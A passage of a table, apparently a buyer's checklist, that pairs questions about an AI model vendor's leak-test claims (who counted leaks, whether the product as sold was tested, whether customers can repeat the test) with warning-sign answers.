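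| Who or what counted the leaks? | A model did, and the vendor has no error rates for it |
| How much work did the assistant complete in those runs? | The figure comes from a different test, or doesn't exist |
| Did they test the product as sold? | The model, the framework or the memory settings have changed since |
| Can a customer repeat the test? | The vendor won't provide test accounts or logs of tool calls and memory |
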